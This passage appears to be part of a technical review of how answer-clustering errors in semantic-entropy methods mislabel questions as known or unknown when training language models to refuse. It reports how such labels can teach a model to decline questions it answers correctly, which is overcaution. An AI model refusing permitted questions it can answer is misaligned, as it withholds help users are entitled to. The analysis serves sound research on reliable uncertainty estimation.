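*TinyV* (2025) gives examples of such rejections from ordinary mathematical training data. One rule-based grader rejected "f(x)=2x" because the reference answer had spaces, and an interval ending in ∞ because the reference had +∞. Xin's constructed rewrites show which notations cause failures but not how often failures occur in practice, since models do not produce every notation equally often.

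The accuracy of rule-based graders on real model answers varies with the subject. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that they recognise 86% to 93% of correct mathematical answers but only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions. In one audit it cites, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct, most often with a difference in language, formatting or notation. *General-Reasoner* (2025) tested graders on 50,000 answers to questions from many fields, all of which Gemini-2.0-Flash had judged correct. A rule-based grader accepted 22.2% on average and a trained model 78.7%. Gemini will have made some mistakes, but the rules did worst on lists and free text, where rules are hard to write in advance.

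The failures also tend to fall on the same questions. Gupta and Joshi cite an intraclass correlation of 0.53 between a grader's errors on eight answers to the same question, where 0 would mean that an error on one answer gives no information about the others. Shared difficulty may explain part of this. If clustering errors are correlated in the same way, they won't average out over ten samples. Most questions will be unaffected, and a few will have their clusters badly broken up.

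Language models used as graders accept wrong answers more often than rule-based graders do. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, one rule-based grader rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. An LLM grader rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. There are exceptions, including a mathematical reward model that accepted 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. On numerical answers, rule-based and string-matching clusterers should therefore mainly produce false splits, which move labels towards unknown. An LLM judge carries more risk of false merges, which move labels towards known.

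Rules can also wrongly merge answers. One grader in Xin's audit allows a relative difference of one part in ten thousand. It rejects 1,001 as a match for 1,000 but accepts 10,001 for 10,000, and it accepted every answer that was off by one from that size upwards. In a clusterer, the same tolerance would keep consecutive years apart but merge consecutive counts of 10,000 or more.

How an LLM judge treats notation depends partly on its prompt. *ZoomGain* (2026), a work on training data for vision models, uses a clustering prompt with instructions to normalise spelling, number words and abbreviations, and to keep different counts and times apart. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026), which deals with ambiguous questions, uses a prompt with instructions to separate answers that differ in date, number or specificity, but none about notation. "One thousand" and "1,000" are the same number, so a judge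 that applies either prompt correctly would group them. A less accurate judge may be more likely to split them under the second prompt.

Units, currencies and dates can also cause grouping errors, but these studies give no error rates for them. Ravichander and colleagues left out pairs that needed only reasoning about time, and Xin treated units as a matter of specification. To group "5 km" with "5,000 m", a clusterer has to convert one into the other. String matching and cosine similarity don't do this, so they may split the pair. Embeddings may also place "5 km" close to "5 m", and "$500" close to "£500", because each pair differs by only one character. A clusterer that relies on embeddings may then merge these answers even though they mean different things.

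Dates in figures can be ambiguous as well as hard to match. "04/03/1998" means 4 March in Britain and April 3 in the United States. If the other samples all read "4 March 1998", grouping them is reasonable, but if they contain both dates, nothing in the string settles where it belongs. (Rounded numbers and dates of unequal precision are a different matter, because there the right grouping is itself open to dispute.)

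### Program code

False merges are most extreme in code. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Entropy*, had five models from OpenAI and Google solve 1,711 programming problems in Python, Java and SQL. They collected eleven programs per problem and clustered them with the kind of NLI model that Kuhn and colleagues used for short answers. On Python and SQL, all eleven programs fell into a single cluster for more than 80% of the problems.

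Refusal tuning would label all these problems known at any threshold, but the models solved far fewer. GPT-4o-mini solved 21% of the SQL problems. If at least 80% of them had one cluster, at least 59% of the SQL problems would have been labelled known with a wrong program as the training target. Some of those targets would be wrong even with perfect clustering, because a model can make the same mistake eleven times, but the clusterer left almost no chance of detecting the others.

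Semantic entropy was correspondingly uninformative about whether the code was correct. Its AUROC was 0.47 to 0.58 on SQL and 0.48 to 0.56 on Java. On Python it was 0.50 to 0.53 for four of the models and 0.74 for Gemini-2.5-Pro.

Bouchard and colleagues attribute the collapse to the NLI model's inability to distinguish programs that behave differently. This fits the model's training on MNLI, which consists of prose. Two attempts at the same programming problem usually share a function name, a structure and much of their vocabulary. A program that tests for "less than" and one that tests for "less than or equal to" may differ by one character but give different results. The NLI model therefore merges conflicting programs, even though it splits matching prose answers when one has extra words.

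The NLI model's probabilities contained useful information, but much of it was lost when the clusterer turned them into verdicts. Bouchard and colleagues also computed a continuous score, the average probability that the original program and a sampled one do not contradict each other. Its AUROC was about 0.70 on Python and 0.67 to 0.79 on SQL.

They then replaced the NLI model with an LLM judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash, and asked it whether two programs would give the same outputs for all valid inputs. The resulting entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 on Python. To check the clusters, they ran the programs. In 96.1% of the Python clusters with more than one member, all the programs gave identical outputs on the test inputs. The SQL check used a weaker standard, and in 93.1% to 96.7% of clusters the queries either all passed or all failed.

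The judge's main errors were false splits. Among Python programs with identical outputs, it placed 10.3% to 17.9% outside the largest matching cluster. Among correct SQL queries, the figure was 42.4% to 45.1%, probably because there are many ways to write the same query. These rates are upper bounds, since programs that agree on a finite set of tests may differ on other inputs.

Bouchard and colleagues call these splits conservative because they overstate uncertainty, and note that AUROC stayed high despite them. That is a fair defence of a detection score, since AUROC depends only on how questions rank and doesn't change if every entropy rises by the same amount. But the same rise would change the label of any question whose entropy crosses τ. A developer could raise τ to offset the average inflation, but a problem with many equivalent solutions would still look harder than it is. For code,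 an NLI clusterer therefore moves labels strongly towards known, while an LLM judge moves them more moderately towards unknown.

### Hedged answers and refusals

Some samples are worded more firmly than others. Abdaljalil and colleagues give six answers to the question of which planet is third from the sun. Three mean Earth ("It is Earth", "The answer is Earth" and "I think it could be Earth"), two mean Saturn ("The answer is Saturn" and "It is not Earth, it's Saturn") and one means Mars. The correct grouping has three clusters, but NLI clustering produced five. Five clusters of six answers must consist of one pair and four single answers, so the entropy rose from 1.01 to 1.56. At a threshold of 1.25 or 1.5, the label would change from known to unknown.

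With the two Saturn answers, the NLI model reacted to the negation in the text and failed to use the question. Abdaljalil and colleagues explain that the plain answer does not entail the longer one because the plain answer contains no negation. But only one planet can be third from the sun, so any reader would infer from "Saturn" that the answer is not Earth. Given the question, each answer entails the other.

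The hedge is harder to classify. "It is Earth" entails "I think it could be Earth" at most in the sense that whatever is true is possible, and the hedge does not entail the plain answer. Under the strict rule, an NLI model should keep them apart, whereas the relaxed rule would join them if the model detected the one-way entailment. Joining them makes more sense for labelling, because the hedge does not name a different planet. If they were kept apart, a model that always answers Earth but starts half its answers with "I think" would appear uncertain.

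Grouping hedged answers with plain ones discards the doubt that the hedges express. Ten answers like "I'm not sure, perhaps Paris" form a single cluster, so the question is labelled known, and its training target may well include the hedge. The prompt in *ZoomGain* instead restricts clustering to what it calls committed answers. This avoids treating a guess as a firm answer, but the judge must then decide how much hedging is too much, which adds another possible error.

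A refusal contains no answer to compare. Matta and colleagues removed refusals and truncated outputs before measuring agreement, whereas Farquhar and colleagues treated a majority of refusals as maximum uncertainty. If a developer does neither, the clusterer may group all the refusals together or, if their wording differs enough, separate "I don't know" from "I can't find that information".

These choices can produce any label. Suppose a model answers "Paris" four times and declines six times.

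| Treatment of the six refusals | Entropy | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove them | 0 | known | known |
| Put them in one cluster | 0.67 | unknown | known |
| Put each in its own cluster | 1.75 | unknown | unknown |
| Set entropy to the maximum | 2.30 | unknown | unknown |

Removing refusals is the riskiest choice for refusal tuning. If the model declined nine times and answered "Paris" once, the entropy would be zero because only one answer would remain. The exclusion is reasonable for Matta and colleagues, who wanted to measure confidence among the answers a model does give, but in refusal tuning it discards the clearest available sign that the model should decline.

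The damage also depends on the standard response. If that is also a refusal, the label makes no difference. If it is an answer, removing the refusals trains the model to give that answer even though most of its samples were refusals. Splitting differently worded refusals into separate groups instead trains it to decline, which at least matches most of its samples.

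## Partial answers and differences in precision

A clusterer that separates "1,000" from "one thousand" is clearly wrong. The right grouping is less clear for "Rome" and "Italy" when the question is where Enrico Fermi was born. Both answers are true, and "Rome" entails "Italy" but not the reverse, so the strict rule puts them in separate clusters. This raises the entropy, and the question may be labeled "unknown" even though the model never gave a false answer.

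### When one answer contains another

The earlier question about when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service is a case like this. Farquhar and colleagues put it to Llama 2 Chat 70B, a Meta model from 2023, whose main answer was "1 October 1998". Of the three further samples they print, two gave the same date and one gave only "1998". Under strict clustering, that difference was enough to flag the answer as a likely confabulation. The dataset's reference answer was "1998", so the main answer was correct and more precise than necessary. Ordinary entropy, which ignores meaning and was the weaker measure overall, did not flag it.

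If ten samples split in about the same proportion, with seven full dates and three bare years, the entropy is 0.61. This is above the two lowest thresholds that Tjandra and colleagues tried, 0.25 and 0.5. At either threshold, the question counts as unknown, and fine-tuning teaches the model to decline it even though all ten answers were correct.

The same pattern occurs with places, names, lists and figures, and each has its own complication.

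| Question | Fuller answer | Partial answer | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where was Fermi born? | "Rome" | "Italy" | The clusterer has to know where Rome is |
| Who was crowned in 1953? | "Queen Elizabeth II" | "Queen Elizabeth" | The short form may be vague or merely informal |
| Who founded Google? | "Larry Page and Sergey Brin" | "Larry Page" | A short list may imply that it is complete |
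| How high is Everest? | "8,849 metres" | "8,800 metres" | Read as exact figures, the two conflict |

With lists and figures, the verdict can change from one-way entailment to contradiction. "Larry Page" follows from "Larry Page and Sergey Brin" if it means that Page was a founder, but contradicts it if it means that Page was the only one. A model might also answer "Larry Page" in some samples and "Sergey Brin" in others. Neither name entails the other, so even the relaxed rule gives no reason to join them directly. Whether a rounded figure is acceptable depends on how much rounding the question allows. "8,800 metres" is a fair answer about a mountain's height, but a bank customer with a balance of £8,849 would not accept "£8,800".

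### Whether a correct grouping exists

The definition of a label flip assumes that a correct clustering exists. For "1998" and "1 October 1998", that isn't obvious.

One view is that the question determines whether answers of different precision belong together. If a user asks in what year BSkyB launched the service, "1998" is a complete answer and belongs with one that also gives the day and month. If the user asks for the exact date, "1998" is incomplete and the two answers belong apart. Farquhar and colleagues lean toward this view and take the BSkyB result as a sign that clustering needs context. On this view, two-way entailment is the wrong test because it compares everything that two answers convey, including details the user didn't ask for. The view is hard to apply to the many questions that begin with "when" or "where" and don't specify a level of precision.

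Others treat a vague answer as a sign of partial ignorance. A model that answers "Queen Elizabeth" may be uncertain which Elizabeth is correct, and a clusterer that merges this answer with "Queen Elizabeth II" loses that uncertainty. *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues, 2026) builds an uncertainty measure on this idea. But a model can also give a short answer because it tends to be brief or was told to be. The paper's prompt told the models to answer as briefly as possible, so a model might leave out "II" even if it would always choose the same queen.

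People don't fully agree on precision either. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, asked two annotators to compare 200 pairs of answers and decide whether one was more precise, both were equally precise, or the two couldn't be compared. The annotators initially agreed on 68% of the pairs. Many of the answers were open-ended, and the annotators would probably have agreed more often on dates. Still, a developer who checks a clusterer against human labels should expect some disagreement even between careful annotators.

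### What scoring at several levels of precision reveals

If vague answers signal ignorance, models should become vaguer when they know less. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) provides a way to check this with GRANOLA QA, which replaces the single reference answer with a list ordered from precise to coarse. For the headquarters of the Guildhall School of Music and Drama, the list might be "Barbican Centre", "London" and "UK". An answer counts as accurate if it matches any level. A separate informativeness score gives full credit for the most precise level and reduces the credit by a fixed factor for each coarser level.

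Yona and colleagues applied this to 12,452 questions about people, places and works. With ordinary decoding, Google's 2023 model PaLM 2-L matched the most precise level on 49.5% of the questions, only a coarser level on 5.6%, and no level on the remaining 44.9%. When the model lacked a detail, it usually gave a wrong one instead of leaving it out. Vague answers were therefore a poor sign of missing knowledge in this model, which weakens the case for treating an occasional "1998" as strong evidence of it.

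Models more often show ignorance by giving conflicting details. Asked when the economist Mark Bils was born, ChatGPT gave 22 March, 19 May and 15 August, all in 1958, which was the correct year. Any competent clusterer separates these dates, because they contradict one another. If ten samples gave ten different birthdays in 1958, the question would count as unknown at every threshold. Without any clustering mistake, fine-tuning would then teach the model to withhold the year, even though every sample had it right.

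Yona and colleagues recovered such knowledge with a method called DRAG, which samples several answers and prompts a language model to state what they have in common. Giving credit for coarser answers raised measured accuracy by about 5 points under ordinary decoding and by nearly 20 points under DRAG. A prompt that invited the model to abstain cut its errors from 42% to 31%, but 17% of its responses became refusals. With DRAG, only 6% were refusals and 16% were correct but coarse. They concluded that dividing questions into "know" and "don't know" is too coarse.

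They also found that BLEURT, a learned measure of text similarity, gave a mean score of 0.28 to answers that were correct only at a coarser level than the reference, compared with 0.26 for wrong answers and 0.83 for precise correct ones. A clusterer that relies on similarity may therefore be unable to tell a partial answer from a false one. They found that coarse answers are also easier to guess. A model that has never encountered a particular person can answer "Russia" ten times because the name sounds Russian, and this agreement looks the same as agreement based on knowledge.

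Ellinger and Groh used training labels with several levels of precision. They sampled 20 answers to each question about the birth or death of well-known people. A parser turned each date into all the coarser values it implies, so "14 March 1879" also counted as support for March 1879, for 1879 and for the 1870s. For places, they used the hierarchy of city, region, country and continent in Wikidata, a public database. The training target was the most precise value that at least 16 of the 20 answers supported. If at least 16 answers were usable but no value had that much support, the target was "I don't know".

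This rule works for the BSkyB question whether or not the year and the full date mean the same thing. If 14 of 20 answers gave 1 October 1998 and six gave only 1998, the full date would fall short of 16 votes and the year would have all 20, so the model would learn to answer "1998". Merging the answers could instead make the full date the target, even though six samples did not include it.

Ellinger and Groh's results show that answers with wrong details can still contain correct information. Keeping only the year in dates given by Ministral 3 3B, a small open model, raised its accuracy from 38% to 75%. After fine-tuning, all four models they tested answered more accurately about dates. They also used a score that gives correct answers more credit the more precise they are, gives refusals zero and subtracts a point for errors. Fine-tuning raised Ministral's average score on dates from −0.24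 to 0.30, while keeping only the year raised it to 0.15. The largest model, Gemma 4 31B, scored higher when only the year was kept (0.30) than after fine-tuning (0.16).

Sampled answers can agree on a coarse value, such as a year, and still be wrong. All 20 of Gemma's answers gave 1898 as the birth year of the chemist Harold Urey, but he was born in 1893. On other kinds of question, fine-tuning also led Gemma to replace many refusals with wrong answers.

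The evidence favours grouping "1998" with "1 October 1998" when the only choice is between answering and refusing. Both answers are accurate, and splitting them can produce a refusal label for correct answers. The partial-ignorance view is still right that the training target should not be more precise than the samples support.

### Keeping partial answers as nested sets

Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues proposed Evidential Semantic Entropy, a five-step measure that treats a partial answer and a fuller one as related but does not merge them.

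1. Sample several answers and record the probability that the model assigns to each, without rescaling these probabilities to add up to one.
2. Compare every pair with an NLI model. Merge answers that entail each other, directly or through a longer loop, and keep the remaining one-way entailments as links between clusters.
3. Treat each cluster as a set of possible meanings. If one cluster entails another, its set lies inside the other's. Add an element for whatever belongs to the larger set but not the smaller one, and another for answers that did not appear in the sample.
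4. Give each set the combined probability of its sampled answers. Assign the remaining probability to the set of all meanings, since an unsampled answer could mean anything.
5. Divide the probability of each set equally among its members and take the entropy of the result.

One example is the question of whose coronation William Walton wrote the march *Crown Imperial* for. The correct answer is George VI. The model gives "george vi" with a probability of 0.4, and "george VI", "queen elizabeth ii", "queen elizabeth" and "edward viii" with 0.1 each. The two spellings of George VI merge. "Queen elizabeth ii" entails "queen elizabeth", so its set of meanings lies inside the set for "queen elizabeth". The sampled answers account for 0.8 of the probability, and the remaining 0.2 goes to the set of all five possible meanings.

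| Possible meaning | From its own answers | Share of "queen elizabeth" | Share of unsampled answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| George VI | 0.50 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| Elizabeth II | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Another Queen Elizabeth | 0 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Edward VIII | 0.10 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Anyone else | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The entropy of the last column is 1.27 in the natural logarithms used so far (1.83 bits in the original). Ordinary semantic entropy, which rescales the four clusters' probabilities to add up to one, gives 1.07. If the probability of every sampled answer halves, ordinary semantic entropy stays at 1.07 because the rescaled probabilities don't change, but the new measure rises to 1.52 because unsampled answers now hold 0.6 of the probability.

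Most of the difference in this example comes from the unsampled answers, not from partial answers. With the unsampled probability removed, the nested sets give an entropy of 1.04, compared with 1.07 for separate clusters and 0.90 for merging the two Elizabeths. Nesting therefore lowers the entropy by only 0.03, while the unsampled answers raise it by 0.23.

Nesting has a larger effect when a question's only answers are a full date and a bare year. The table shows the method applied to ten samples, using their frequencies in place of the model's probabilities and assigning no probability to unsampled answers.

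| Full dates | Bare years | Merged | Separate | Nested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 3 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A few vague answers now raise the entropy less than under the strict rule, and at a threshold of 0.5 the BSkyB question is labelled "known". When most answers are vague, nesting gives a higher entropy than complete separation. This fits the idea of partial ignorance, but it also means that one extra detail in one sample can change the label. In the last two rows, ten answers of "1998" have zero entropy, but replacing one with a full date raises it to 0.69, because the method then splits the other nine between that date and the rest of the year.

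Nested sets remove the dependence on order that the relaxed rule introduces. With six answers of "1 October 1998", three of "1998" and one of "5 October 1998", the nested entropy is 0.80 whichever answer comes first.

Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues tested the measure as a detector of wrong answers, using ten Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models from 2023 on four datasets, with five short samples per question. Across these 40 combinations, it beat each of seven alternatives significantly more often than expected by chance, but the gains were modest. With Llama-2-7b, AUROC rose from 0.817 to 0.832 on TriviaQA and from 0.860 to 0.886 on arithmetic problems, but fell from 0.776 to 0.773 on SQuAD.

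None of their tests separates the effect of nesting from that of the unsampled probability. For Llama-2-7b, that probability alone had an AUROC of 0.892 on the arithmetic problems, better than the full method. It did less well with the larger Falcon model. In one example, Falcon wrongly named Charles Dickens as the creator of Wilkie Collins's character Sergeant Cuff. Ordinary semantic entropy was zero, so all the samples shared a cluster and there was nothing to nest. The new measure was still 0.33, entirely because of the unsampled answers.

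An appendix compares the clusters with those from the ordinary procedure on TriviaQA. It counts wrongly joined pairs, which share a cluster without entailing each other in both directions, and wrongly separated pairs, which entail each other in both directions but are in different clusters. For Llama-2-7b, the average number of wrongly joined pairs fell from 0.006 to 0.002, while wrongly separated pairs rose from 0.024 to 0.030. For the larger Falcon model, wrongly joined pairs fell from 0.012 to 0.004, and wrongly separated pairs stayed at 0.028. These counts treat the NLI model's judgments as correct, so they measure how consistently each procedure applies those judgments and would not show when the model misjudges a paraphrase.

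The method's need for output probabilities is a minor obstacle for refusal tuning, since developers usually have full access to the model they are training. Long answers are a bigger problem because any particular sentence has a low probability. Nearly all the probability mass therefore falls on unsampled answers, even when the model would express the same fact every time.

### Questions with several right answers

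Some questions have several correct answers that differ in meaning. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, compare two questions about painkillers. A model asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol answers "acetaminophen" in 18 of 20 samples. When asked for an over-the-counter drug for a headache, it answers "ibuprofen" twelve times and "acetaminophen" six times, so it is again right in 18 of 20. If the two wrong answers to each question match each other, the entropy is 0.33 for the Tylenol question and 0.90 for the headache question. At a threshold of 0.5, the model would learn to answer the first question and decline the second.

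The clusters here are correct because ibuprofen and acetaminophen are different drugs, so by definition there is no label flip, and a better clusterer would not help. The mistake is inferring ignorance from disagreement among the sampled answers.

To measure the effect, Wang and colleagues wrote 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six correct answers, using templates such as "name one person who received this award between these years". As the number of correct answers rose from one to six, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B (2024) rose from 48.0% to 61.7%, while its confidence, measured by semantic entropy, fell from 60.8 to 45.2 out of 100. Mixing the four kinds of question lowered the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.789 to 0.725.

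Agreement among samples fell more for larger models, by 0.154 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama compared with 0.056 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the larger model's broader knowledge, which lets it alternate among more of the correct answers. On questions with several correct answers, an agreement rule would therefore penalise broader knowledge.

Adding up the probabilities of the sampled answers without clustering them gave better results, with an AUROC of 0.767 on the mixed questions. This sum is closely related to the unsampled probability in Evidential Semantic Entropy, because when the sum is high, little probability is left for answers that did not appear. A model that divides nearly all its probability between two correct drugs gets a high sum, but the division also raises its entropy, which is treated as a sign of uncertainty.

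Ilia and Aziz (2024) argue more broadly in *Variability Need Not Imply Error* that the spread of a model's answers need not show whether any of them is right. Their example is "What is a date?", to which a fruit, a calendar day and a romantic meeting are all good answers. They propose asking a judge whether each sampled answer is adequate and using the share of adequate answers as the confidence score, which they call PROBAR. If all the sampled answers are adequate, the score is 1 regardless of how many clusters they form.

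The tests compared PROBAR with semantic entropy on four OPT models (Meta, 2022) with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. Each model gave ten samples per prompt. The prompts were 246 questions about passages (half of the questions were ambiguous), 1,070 ambiguous factual questions from the AmbigQA dataset, and 200 next-word prediction prompts. PROBAR generally did better, including on the unambiguous questions, where it could catch answers that were consistent but wrong. The exception was the 13-billion-parameter model on AmbigQA.

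In one test, Ilia and Aziz grouped the answers to 50 ambiguous questions by hand, which removes the clusterer's mistakes. Semantic entropy computed from these groups still predicted errors less well than PROBAR did with an automatic judge. The sample is small, and they divided the entropy by its maximum for the number of clusters, so the score differs from the one that refusal tuning compares with τ. The result is still good evidence that many labels for ambiguous questions would be wrong even with perfect clusters.

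PROBAR's judge can check the text when a question is about a passage, but for factual questions without one it relies on its own knowledge, so its mistakes would enter the labels directly.

### Questions with several readings

When a question is ambiguous, a model can still interpret it the same way in every sampled answer. On AmbigQA, Ilia and Aziz found that the OPT models' answers varied mostly in wording, not in the interpretation of the question.

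Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, separated ambiguity from the other causes of uncertainty. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single correct answer, one that accepts any of several answers, and one so vague that the right response is to ask what the user means. They tested five models, including GPT-4.1, and measured how much accuracy improves when a system rejects the answers with the highest uncertainty. On their scale, random rejection scores 0 and ideal rejection scores 1. Semantic entropy scored 0.589 on single-answer questions, 0.429 on questions with several acceptable answers, and 0.444 on a mixture of single-answer and vague questions.

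The two drops have opposite causes. When a question has several correct answers, its uncertainty score rises and it is more likely to be labelled unknown. Vague questions receive lower scores than clear questions that the models get wrong, because the models almost never asked for clarification and instead answered one interpretation with apparent confidence. If labels were based on agreement between sampled answers, many vague questions would be labelled known, and fine-tuning would then reinforce the habit of guessing what the user meant.

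Total semantic entropy is a poor detector of ambiguity. In *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026) generated clarified versions of each question and measured how much of the uncertainty about the answer came from differences between those versions. On 1,971 AmbigQA questions, total semantic entropy separated ambiguous questions from clear ones with an AUROC of about 0.52, close to guessing. The part of the uncertainty that came from differences between versions reached 0.60 to 0.67. A high value for that part is a reason to ask the user for clarification, an option that the labels "known" and "unknown" do not provide.

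How often this matters depends on where the training questions come from. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that the AmbigQA study found ambiguity in more than half of natural search queries, and that about 16% of TriviaQA questions, which trivia enthusiasts wrote, are ambiguous. Refusal tuning on search queries therefore exposes far more labels to the problem than tuning on trivia questions.

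## How often clusterers err and how many labels that flips

Most of the clustering errors described so far come from single examples or from tests designed to provoke them. A developer deciding how far to trust a set of labels needs the error rate on ordinary answers. Several groups have compared clusterers with human judgement, and the share they found correct ranges from 61% to about 95%. Much of this variation is due to differences in what they counted.

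### What the audits counted

Kuhn and colleagues checked their NLI clusterer on a 13-billion-parameter OPT model's answers to questions from TriviaQA and from CoQA, a dataset of conversations about a passage. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) had one annotator sort 100 answers to each of 131 questions, then compared the annotator's groups with those of an NLI model and an LLM judge. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, inspected complete sets of clusters for 100 Google search questions. Chejarla (2026), in *Anchor and Check*, looked only at pairs of answers that an NLI model had merged. *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) had two annotators group lists of five answers by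 meaning and give each list a confidence score, then compared those scores with an LLM judge's.

| Audit | Clusterer | Unit | Correct, or in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn and colleagues, TriviaQA | DeBERTa-large (NLI) | 300 samples | 92.7% |
| Kuhn and colleagues, CoQA | DeBERTa-large (NLI) | 300 samples | about 95% |
| Kuhn and colleagues, temperature 1.5 | DeBERTa-large (NLI) | 100 classifications | 61% |
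| McCabe and colleagues | DeBERTaV3 (NLI) | pairs of answers | 85% to 89% |
| McCabe and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini (judge) | pairs of answers | 80% to 84% |
| Lamb and colleagues | DeBERTa-v2-XXLarge (NLI) | clusters for 100 questions | 94% |
| Chejarla | DeBERTa-v3-small (NLI) | 200 merged pairs | 87.5% acceptable, 4.5% debatable, 8% clearly wrong |
| *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* | Qwen2.5 (judge) | scores for 100 lists | 66% identical, 91% within one point |

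Kuhn and colleagues used the same clusterer in all three of their checks, so the answers caused the fall to 61%. At temperature 1.5, many answers were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage, which have no clearly correct grouping. Kuhn and colleagues recommend a temperature of 0.5. Tjandra and colleagues sampled at 1.0, for which no comparable figure exists, but they used a newer, instruction-tuned model, which usually stays coherent at that setting. The 61% therefore shows the risk of grouping incoherent samples, but it is not an estimate for refusal tuning.

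An accuracy figure for one kind of answer may not hold for another. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) used the majority vote of three annotators as the correct entailment label, then chose the NLI model that was most accurate on a dataset from the paper's own domain.

McCabe and colleagues counted pairs, much as Farquhar and colleagues did when comparing clusterers with human raters. Counting pairs makes small mistakes look large. If a clusterer separates one of ten equivalent answers from the rest, it gets nine of the 45 pairs wrong, so 80% agreement can result from a single misplaced answer. The questions were also unusual in that each had more than one correct answer, as in "Name a continent on Earth".

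The NLI model agreed with the annotator on more pairs than the LLM judge did. But the judge scored higher on normalised mutual information, which measures how much information two groupings share (0.71 to 0.72, against 0.61 to 0.64). McCabe and colleagues considered the two methods roughly equal and used the NLI model because it was cheaper.

The lists of five answers give a lower figure because one wrong comparison can change a whole list's score. Five answers form ten pairs, so if each verdict on a pair independently had a 95% chance of being correct, all ten would be correct for only 60% of lists. The researchers emphasise that the judge was usually within one point of the human score and call it a robust proxy for human grouping. That is reasonable for a graded confidence score, but one point may decide whether a question is labelled known or unknown, since moving one answer out of a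 unanimous group of five raises the entropy from 0 to 0.50.

Chejarla's 8% error rate applies only to merges. The NLI model merged 9,812 of the 297,463 pairs it compared, so an 8% error rate would mean about 785 false merges, or 0.3% of all comparisons. A single rater judged the sample, and ten of the 16 clear errors joined short proper nouns from TriviaQA, such as "kiwano" and "kiwi".

The audit did not cover the 287,651 pairs that the model kept apart. If even 1% of them had the same meaning, the model made nearly 2,900 false splits, far more than its false merges.

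For labelling, clustering errors are most usefully counted per question. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) measures error as the share of questions for which some cluster contains both an answer that matches the reference and one that doesn't. This measure catches the merges most likely to hide a wrong answer, but it misses false splits and merges of two different wrong answers.

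### The source of the 94% figure

One high accuracy figure for LLM judges rests on a misattribution. In July 2026, Matta and colleagues used a Qwen3 model to group sampled answers and acknowledged that false splits and false merges could distort their results. They defended the method by citing Lamb and colleagues for the claim that audits of LLM-judge clustering on short factual questions report about 94% accuracy.

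Lamb and colleagues audited an NLI clusterer, DeBERTa, on ten answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 100 questions. Claude 4.5 checked whether every cluster contained only equivalent answers and whether different clusters had different meanings, and the researchers then reviewed its verdicts by hand. Because Claude only checked the clusters that DeBERTa had formed, the 94% provides no evidence about how well LLM judges form clusters.

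It is still useful evidence about NLI clusterers, but the human reviewers started from Claude's verdicts, so they may have overlooked errors that Claude missed. Lamb and colleagues also don't state what the percentage is a share of. It is most naturally read as a share of questions, because they sampled 100 questions and Claude's two checks together cover a question's whole set of clusters. On that reading, six questions had an error, and with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 12%.

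Most of the errors were false splits among refusals and other answers that conveyed a lack of information, such as those beginning "I am not sure, but". These errors do little harm in refusal tuning because they push the label towards "unknown" on questions that the model already tends to decline. Matta and colleagues discarded refusals before computing confidence, so these errors would hardly affect their results either.

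Direct evidence on LLM judges is mixed. Farquhar and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 agreed well with human raters. GPT-4o-mini matched the annotator on 80% to 84% of pairs. Qwen2.5 gave the same score as the human on 66% of lists and was within one point on 91%. All these judges date from 2024 or earlier, and current models may do considerably better.

### Whether the errors matter

Researchers who use clustering as one step in a larger study tend to find it reliable enough. Lamb and colleagues read their audit as confirming the results of Kuhn and colleagues. *Propaganda AI* (2025), which studies unusual divergences between different models' answers, reports that a manual check of the clusters found no systematic splitting of equivalent answers or merging of contradictory ones. The paper gives no error rate, and the check concentrated on cases that the method had flagged as divergent. A false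 merge hides a divergence, so this check would seldom uncover one.

A stronger argument for reliability is that semantic entropy works despite clustering errors such as the split over BSkyB's launch date. Across 30 combinations of model and task with sentence-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues measured a mean AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning.

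Hoche and colleagues call the comparison of answers the bottleneck of these methods. Their best evidence is that AUROC rose substantially when they replaced only this step. Bouchard and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for code. They blame the clusters rather than the entropy formula because a simpler score based on the number of clusters also performed near chance.

These findings are compatible because they mostly concern different kinds of answer. The favourable audits cover short factual answers, while the worst failures occur with long answers and code. The studies also set different standards. A clusterer can improve an average or a ranking and still put many individual questions on the wrong side of a threshold.

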